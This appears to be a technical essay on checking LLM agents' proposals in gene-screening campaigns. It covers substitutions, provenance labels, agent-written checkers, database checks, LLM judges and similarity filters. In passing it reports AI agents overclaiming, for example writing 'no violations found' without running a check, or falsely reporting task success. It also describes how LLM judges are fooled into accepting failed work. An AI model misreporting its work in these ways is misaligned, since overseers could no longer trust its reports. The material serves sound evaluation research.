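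A reviewer can also replace genes that were fine. In the letter-rule experiment described earlier, GPT-5.1 removed valid words from 64% of the correct lists. If a model replaces one valid gene with another, the list will pass the code's checks both before and after the review. It is safer to have the reviewer return only verdicts, so that it can't rewrite the list, and have the harness make any replacements.

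BioDiscoveryAgent's optional critic has even more freedom, since it can replace some or all of the genes. Roohani and colleagues describe it as a second language-model agent that looks for mistakes in the main agent's choice. Replacing genes may improve the batch, but it separates the genes from the reasons for choosing them. The main agent writes a reflection and a research plan to go with its list, and the paper presents these as a way to interpret its decisions. If the critic then replaces 60 of the 128 genes, the plan explains at most the other 68. The critic can also introduce invalid genes, so the code has to check the list after the critic has finished.

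The harness causes the third kind of substitution, which can be the largest. When Sonnet 4.5 saw results, the harness filled 39–50% of the model's places with random genes in the middle half of the runs. For Sonnet 4.6, the range was 3–11%. Wainrib and colleagues report these figures, so readers can take them into account. But the example prompts list every tested gene together without marking the ones the harness picked, so someone who read only those prompts would think the model had chosen them all.

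### What random filling can hide

Random replacement genes make it harder to judge the model. With results in the prompt, hits rose from 21.8 on Sonnet 4.5 to 29.3 on Sonnet 4.6. The newer model also chose more of the genes, so the rise may not be entirely due to better choices.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the share of the 1,000 places that random genes filled, and $H$ the total number of hits. Random genes yield 11 hits per 1,000, so the yield of the model's own picks is

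$$\frac{H - 11s}{1000\,(1-s)}$$

With $s$ at 45% for Sonnet 4.5, random genes account for about 5 of the 21.8 hits, and the model's 550 picks account for the other 17, a yield of 3.1%. With $s$ at 7% for Sonnet 4.6, the model's 930 picks account for 28.5 hits, which is also 3.1%. On this calculation, the two models chose genes equally well, and Sonnet 4.6's whole gain came from having fewer random genes.

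This is only an illustration, because it uses the midpoints of two ranges and assumes that a model's picks are equally productive in every round. Across the full ranges, the yield is 2.9–3.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 3.0–3.2% for Sonnet 4.6, so the two remain close.

Without feedback, the upgrade also removed most of the invalid names, but the average number of hits stayed at about 20. If random genes had replaced the invalid names, the newer model would have made about 300 more picks of its own per campaign than the older one. Those extra picks would have had a hit rate of about 1.2%, hardly better than random genes. Having fewer random replacements therefore does not guarantee more hits.

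The two findings could both be right if the extra places came late in the campaign. Sonnet 4.5's invalid names built up over the rounds, so random genes mostly filled later places. By then, a model without results has probably used its best ideas, and its remaining picks may be little better than chance, while a model with results can still follow up on new hits. In the traced campaign without results, the last five rounds produced 11 hits among 500 genes, or 2.2%, close to the 1.9% expected from random picks. In a campaign with results on the same feature, the last five rounds produced 17 hits, or 3.4%. One campaign of each kind is far too little evidence to settle whether this explanation is right.

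A direct test would be to run Sonnet 4.6 with results but replace a share of its valid picks with random genes, following the pattern of Sonnet 4.5's errors. If the hits fell to about 22, the random genes would explain the difference. If they stayed well above 22, Sonnet 4.6 must also be choosing better.

### Comparing the lists and labelling the items

To detect substitutions, the harness has to save the model's first list $D$ before any review and compare it with the final list $F$. The items in $D \setminus F$ are the ones that someone dropped, and those in $F \setminus D$ are the ones that someone added. The share of the final batch that didn't come from the first list is

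$$\frac{|F \setminus D|}{|F|}$$

In the letter example, the model first wrote C, E, M, C and then returned C, D, F, G. The comparison shows that E and M disappeared and that D, F and G are new, so three quarters of the final list are substitutions. It doesn't show that G replaced the second C, because a set holds C only once. The harness should therefore also save the original ordered list.

The comparison needs standard names, or a gene listed first as *BVES* and then as *POPDC1* will look like a substitution. It also needs the model's first list, which is missing if the model drafts and reviews in one reply and prints only the result. The harness should therefore request the draft in one call and the review in another. Processing the long prompt again for the second call costs about 12 cents in the earlier example.

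A comparison shows what changed, but not who changed it or why. For that, each item needs a label that records where it came from. Suppose the harness rejects E, M and the second C, then asks the model for three replacements. The model returns D, F and H. The laboratory has already tested H, so the harness fills the last place at random with G. The record would then look like this:

| Final item | Origin | Replaces | Reason |
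|---|---|---|---|
| C | model, first list | – | – |
| D | model, second request | E | already tested |
| F | model, second request | M | not in the allowed set |
| G | random | second C | duplicate |

The record should keep H too, as a rejected replacement. Without it, anyone reading the log would underestimate how often the model breaks the exclusion rule. Changes made by a critic, nearest-neighbour replacements and names forced by a mask should each have their own label. If the harness takes extra names from a longer list, it should record each one's original position.

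With these labels, a researcher can count hits separately for each origin instead of estimating them as above, and can use the random genes as a control group at no extra cost. At a 45% random share, 100 campaigns of 1,000 genes would include about 45,000 random genes and 500 random hits, enough to compare the model's picks with chance. A single campaign would have only about five random hits, too few for a reliable comparison.

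A researcher can also use the labels to stop a bad batch before the laboratory pays for it. From the sixth round on, about 60% of Sonnet 4.5's names were invalid, so random genes would have made up more than half of a typical batch. The researcher might prefer to pause the campaign, change the prompt or switch models. To allow this, the harness can hold any batch in which the share of substitutions exceeds a preset limit, say 10%, until someone has looked at it.

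## Checks that a language model writes or carries out

The harness can run an exact check only after someone has written it, and some rules are added too late for that. For example, a researcher might tell the agent partway through a campaign to propose no more than five genes from any one family. The agent could write its own code to enforce the rule, look up its claims in a database, or pass its list to another model. All three give it more information than rereading the list, but a model still makes some of the decisions.

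### When the agent writes the code

Many agents can run programs. Such an agent can check 100 genes against a tested set of 500 by writing a few lines of Python that load both lists and print the names they share, instead of reading through the lists itself. This fixes the weakest part of self-review, because the program compares every name exactly, however long the lists are.

The result still depends on what the agent gives the program. If the agent copies the tested set out of its prompt and drops ten names, the program will pass a repeat of any of those ten. If a file fails to load and the program continues with an empty tested set, it will pass every repeat. If the agent compares raw names, *BVES* and *POPDC1*, which are two names for the same gene, will count as different genes. The agent can also change the list after checking a draft, or write "no violations found" without running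 anything.

A harness can detect that last failure from its own records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what agents report with the files they actually touched, as recorded in each run's transcript. In 774 runs the agent had not covered everything, and a language model classified the agent's report as admitting the gap, omitting it or claiming full coverage. A harness can similarly search its transcripts for the output of the list check. Better still, it can run the agent's program on the final batch with the harness's own copies of the allowed and tested sets, so that the agent contributes only the comparison logic.

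### How well agents write checkers

That logic can be wrong too. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for a task and had each write a program that accepts valid solutions and rejects invalid ones. The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks. For 95 tasks, a solution is a set of function calls; for 80, a series of actions in a simulated environment such as a bank's records; and for 47, a software repair.

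The researchers then ran each program on solutions that the model had never seen, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid. The valid ones include one reference solution per task and 1,344 variants that satisfy the same requirements in another form or by another route. The invalid ones include 798 deliberate attempts to fool a checker. The score is

$$\text{score} = \text{\% of valid solutions accepted} + \text{\% of invalid solutions rejected} - 100$$

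with both percentages averaged over tasks. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 14.2 |

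All 19 models did better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. With the DriftBench checklists, by contrast, models never flagged anything. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, 88–96% of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. Such checkers were common even for the strongest model. In a separate set of runs, 31–34% of GPT-6 Astra's checkers rejected everything, depending on the setup.

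Results also depended on the harness around the model. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2, the best result in the study, in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The GPT models all did worse in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, than in the common harness.

Checking a gene list is probably easier than most of these tasks. It most resembles checking function calls, where a program compares names and values with a specification. The models' checkers for function calls accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average, compared with 27.7% for the simulated environments and 40.2% for software repairs.

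One failure is very close to a membership error. The task was to submit a credit-card application for a bank customer and record why the customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that rejected any solution using a tool that wasn't on a list of permitted tools. The task allowed a query that reads the customer's past disputes, but the list omitted it. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them.

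Astra had tried to test this checker on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't use the query. The test also never passed, because the agent had used up its budget of program runs. The agent said so in its final reply and submitted the checker anyway.

Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 checkers to conditions that the task did not impose. In eight cases, the agent had never seen a valid solution pass. In the other eight, its tests had passed only because every solution it tried happened to meet the extra condition. More invalid examples would not have helped, because an invalid solution can break a real rule and the extra condition at once. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split does not show how common each kind is.

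### Testing a list checker

To ensure that the benchmark's own test cases could expose a bad checker, Yin and colleagues required each task's cases to catch three trivial ones. An invalid solution exposes a checker that accepts everything, and a valid solution exposes one that rejects everything. A valid solution that differs from the reference solution exposes a checker that accepts only the reference. They also used *mutation testing*, in which they removed or altered one part of a working checker at a time and required the verdict to change on at least one test case.

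The letter example, with A to L allowed, B, E and H tested and four letters wanted, shows what this means for a list.

| Test list | Right verdict | Faulty checker that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| C, D, F, G | accept | rejects everything |
| L, K, J, I | accept | accepts only C, D, F, G |
| C, D, F, E | reject | accepts everything, or ignores the tested set |
| C, D, F, M | reject | ignores the allowed set |
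| C, D, F, C | reject | ignores duplicates |
| C, D, F | reject | ignores the length |

Each bad list breaks only one rule. The earlier list C, E, M, C would be a poor test, because a checker that ignored the tested set would still reject it for the M or the second C.

None of the six lists includes A, so a checker whose allowed set lacked A would pass every test, much as Astra's incomplete tool list passed its own. Together, the valid lists need to include every untested item. With about 8,000 genes and batches of 100, that takes 80 lists, which a program can generate and check almost instantly. The harness can also compare the checker's allowed set directly with the library file.

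Another test is to break the checker, for instance by deleting the tested-set file, and see whether it still reports a pass. People also write checkers that pass work they haven't checked. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the source benchmarks, 35 of them because the benchmark's program counted skipped tests as passed. A harness should treat a check that didn't finish as a failed check.

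A person can write the four-rule check in twenty lines, so there is little reason to leave it to the agent. Code written by the agent is more useful for a rule that nobody has programmed yet, such as the limit of five genes per family, and the harness can run the same kind of tests on that code before using it.

### Checking claims against a database

Some claims about genes can't be checked against a list. For example, an agent might justify a batch by writing that eight of its genes take part in one signalling pathway. A program can fetch the database entries for those genes, but a person or a language model has to decide whether the entries support the claim.

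GeneAgent, which Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, leaves that decision to the model. It takes a set of genes and works out what biological process they share, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a name for the process and writes an explanation.
2. The agent breaks this text into separate claims, looks up the genes in outside databases, and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
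3. It revises the name and the explanation to fit those verdicts, then checks the revised text again.
4. It writes a final version based on the second set of verdicts.

The agent can draw on 18 databases. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,106 gene sets whose functions experts had already named. To keep it from looking up the answers, they barred it from using a database to check gene sets that came from that database.

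The agent produced 15,903 claims. It found 84% of the checked claims supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted, and gave no clear verdict on the other 7%. Two experts reviewed all 132 claims from ten of the gene sets and judged 122 of the agent's verdicts correct, or 92%. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be from 87% to 96%, and the range should be wider because claims about the same gene set aren't independent. The 92% also combines two kinds of error, so you can't tell from it how often the agent endorsed a false claim.

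The database check improved the final answers, but mostly by a small amount. On the 1,000 sets from the largest source, the average similarity between the agent's name and the experts' name was 0.705, compared with 0.689 for GPT-4 without the check. But the agent produced more names that scored above 0.9, with 170 of 1,106 compared with 104 for GPT-4 without the check.

In the worst cases, according to Wang and colleagues, the agent either rejected a correct name because the databases were too limited to support it or endorsed a wrong name because it had consulted a database that didn't fit the question. A set comparison is prone to the same errors when its list is incomplete or is the wrong list. Incomplete databases are a particular problem in research, where the most interesting claim may be one that nobody has recorded yet. The check should therefore have separate verdicts for "no record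 found" and "refuted".

GeneAgent only partly meets the definition of an external check, because its evidence comes from outside the model but GPT-4 interprets it. If the question is as simple as "Is this a protein-coding gene?", code can read the database field directly, and no model needs to interpret it.

### A different model as judge

Having another model check the list means the agent doesn't judge its own work, but models used as judges are also biased. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a website or a desktop computer, based on the instruction, the screenshots and the agent's actions. Across about 1,300 runs, the judges tended to approve the work even when the agent had failed, a tendency the researchers call *agreement bias*.

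Neither using a different model family nor varying the scoring instructions in 28 ways eliminated the bias. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts raised the detection rate on the web tasks only from 47% to 48%. Voting works when each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong, but on failed web tasks a single verdict was right about 48% of the time. The bias was worse when the model had to choose between success and failure than when it could also choose "partial success".

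Their remedy splits the judging in two. First, the model sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful run should look like. It then judges the actual run with that description in its prompt. The table shows the effect:

| Judge | Failed runs detected, one step → two steps | Successful runs rejected, one step → two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 4% → 10% |
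| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 4% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 6% → 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 10% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 14% → 15% |

Detection rose much more than false alarms did, so the method did more than make the judges stricter. An agent completed 45% of the web tasks alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary judge, and 54% with feedback from a two-step judge. Some of the extra rejections were arguably right. For example, when an agent is told to buy the cheapest product and buys the first search result, the benchmark accepts this if that result is the cheapest. The two-step judge rejects it because the agent never compared prices.

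The first step would add little for the four list rules, because the prompt already defines a valid list exactly. It might help more with a request like "cover a good range of pathways", where the judge could commit to a standard before seeing which genes the agent picked.

Newer judges still let many failures through. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, showed three judges software patches from 35 agents, each working on the same 250 issues. The judges read the patches but couldn't run them, and the researcher used the software's own tests as the standard. These are the medians across the agents:

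| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Working patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

False-acceptance rates varied widely around the medians. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, depending on which agent had written them, and all three judges accepted more failed patches from the stronger agents. On the same issues, the false-acceptance rate was 21–26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half. Li found the same pattern with eight configurations of another agent system.

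A judge's error rates can change when the agent changes, even if the judge doesn't. When Li used error rates measured on an older agent to correct the judges' scores for a newer one, the average error in comparing the two agents rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Anyone who upgrades the model that proposes genes should therefore measure the judge's error rates again on the new model's lists.

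Judges may also give too much weight to what the agent writes about its own work. *OSReward* (2026) reports that judges of computer-use agents wrongly accepted about three times as often as they wrongly rejected, and that they relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Li tested this by randomly including the agent's closing message and found no average effect on how often judges accepted failed patches. Both results may hold, since the tasks were different. In either case, leaving a claim such as "I have checked every gene" out of the judge's prompt has no downside.

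Giving a language-model judge more information doesn't always make it more accurate. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges tried to tell real successes from runs in which a customer-service agent had wrongly reported success. None reached an AUROC above 0.65, and giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full specification of the right outcome changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632. The judges treated long sequences of actions as a sign of completion, even when those actions had changed nothing. A judge could make the same mistake with a long log of list-checking.

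Some judges instead reject too many correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one model trained to score mathematics answers accepted only 2.0% of the wrong ones but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) found that two small judges of factual claims were also too strict. Replacing the judge may reduce one kind of error but increase the other. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), switching one checking system to GPT-5.4 removed about 27 wrong acceptances per pass through the test set but added about 238 wrong rejections.

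*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the worker did not use. By that standard, a second model is a poor choice for checking exact list rules, because it reads the same two lists as the worker.

### "Nothing too similar to what was tried"

Code can't fully settle every rule about lists. A researcher may want to avoid near-repeats as well as exact ones, such as a molecule that differs from a failed one by a single atom. One approach is to turn each item into an embedding and compare directions. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the *cosine similarity* is

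$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way. The program rejects a new item if its similarity to any earlier item exceeds a threshold. This calculation is perfectly repeatable. The uncertain part is whether a high score means "too similar" in the sense that the researcher intended.

Published similarity thresholds for duplicates vary. *STELLAR* (2026), a system for testing chatbots, treats anything above 0.8 as a duplicate, while *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses 0.95 for computer programs. These thresholds aren't directly comparable, because different embedding models give different scores to the same pair. Screening for near-duplicates removed 30% of the designs that the model proposed in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026).

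The evidence on whether such filters help is mixed. In ShinkaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. One task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Lange and colleagues found that rejecting programs above 0.95 similarity improved the results substantially. Adding a model that judged whether a similar program was meaningfully different improved them only slightly more.

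Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tried the same kinds of filter on five tasks, including the circles. They ran each filter in 12 different harnesses and averaged the best scores. Two of the tasks show the range of results:

| Filter | Shortest route through 100 cities (lower is better) | Circle packing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,719 ± 16 | 2.44 ± 0.08 |
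| Exact duplicates only | 1,721 ± 12 | 2.04 ± 0.44 |
| Similarity above 0.95 | 1,777 ± 29 | 2.19 ± 0.38 |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 1,775 ± 17 | 2.34 ± 0.26 |
| Above 0.95, and a judge agrees | 1,744 ± 46 | 2.33 ± 0.23 |
| Above 0.8, and a judge agrees | 1,735 ± 37 | 2.26 ± 0.30 |

Both thresholds made the routes about 3% longer, while removing exact duplicates made almost no difference. For the circles, the average was lower with every filter than without one, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude that the filters did harm. On the other three tasks, none of the filters clearly beat running without one. The filters generally made the proposals more varied, but that alone wasn't enough to improve the results.

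In this design, the judge could make the filter more lenient but not stricter. The harness consulted the judge about items that scored above the threshold, and rejected an item only if the judge also found nothing meaningfully new in it. A near-repeat that scored below the threshold never reached the judge. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) instead describes a program that finds the three most similar earlier items and a judge that decides whether the new one is novel enough. This check is meant to catch trivial variants, such as a mathematics problem with new numbers.

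The two circle-packing results may differ because the filters served different purposes. Lange and colleagues rejected similar programs before running them, which saved evaluations. Sakarvadia and colleagues scored every proposal first, then used the filter to decide which ones could be examples in later prompts. The exclusion rule is meant to avoid running the same test twice, so their results don't count against it, but they do suggest caution about removing similar items from the history that the model sees. Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that a light filter at 0.98 was enough for choosing a starting pool, and that much stricter filters lowered the pool's quality.

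A threshold that is too high lets near-repeats through, which wastes tests, but the results at least reveal the waste. When the threshold is too low, the filter throws out good candidates, and nobody finds out because the laboratory never tests them. In the campaign that Wainrib and colleagues traced, a strict similarity rule could have blocked all ten of the *KLK* genes that the agent tested after its first *KLK* hit. Three of them were hits, whereas ten random genes would have produced about 0.2 on average.

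To estimate how many hits the threshold rejects, the harness can send a small random share of the rejected items, say one in twenty, to the laboratory and compare their hit rate with that of the accepted ones. Before relying on a similarity threshold, the researcher should see whether an exact rule would do. "At least five degrees from any temperature already tried" and "no more than five genes from one family" both limit similarity, and code can enforce them with a table of past temperatures or gene families.

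### Choosing a checker

If a rule is exact, code checks it better than any language-model judge. Otherwise, the harm a missed violation would do determines how strict a judge should be, and sometimes whether to use one.

Suppose that 5 of 100 items break a rule, and that the judges make errors at the median rates Li found for software patches:

| Checker | Bad items let through | Good items rejected |
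|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0 | 21.1 |

Compared with no check, Gemini stops 1.7 bad items and rejects 9.1 good ones. That is worthwhile only if letting a bad item through does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If it does more than about nine times as much harm, GPT-6 Sol is the better choice. The rates would be different for a gene list, but anyone who has measured a judge on the agent's own errors can do the same calculation.

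| | A miss is cheap | A miss is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule is exact** | Code, which the agent may write if it passes the tests above | Code that a person has written or reviewed, with the harness holding any batch that fails or that the code couldn't check |
| **The rule needs judgement** | A similarity threshold or a model judge, or no check if wrong rejections would cost more | A strict judge to flag items, and a person to decide |

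A repeated gene belongs in the top left, since it breaks an exact rule and wastes one place in the batch. A gene that the laboratory can't test also belongs there if the ordering system would reject it anyway. If an agent orders chemicals without anyone checking the order, "only compounds that the laboratory is licensed to hold" belongs in the top right, and "nothing likely to explode when mixed" in the bottom right. For that last rule, the person should also look at a sample of the items that the judge didn't flag, because if the judge accepts 40% of the bad items, a person who looks only at flagged items won't see them.
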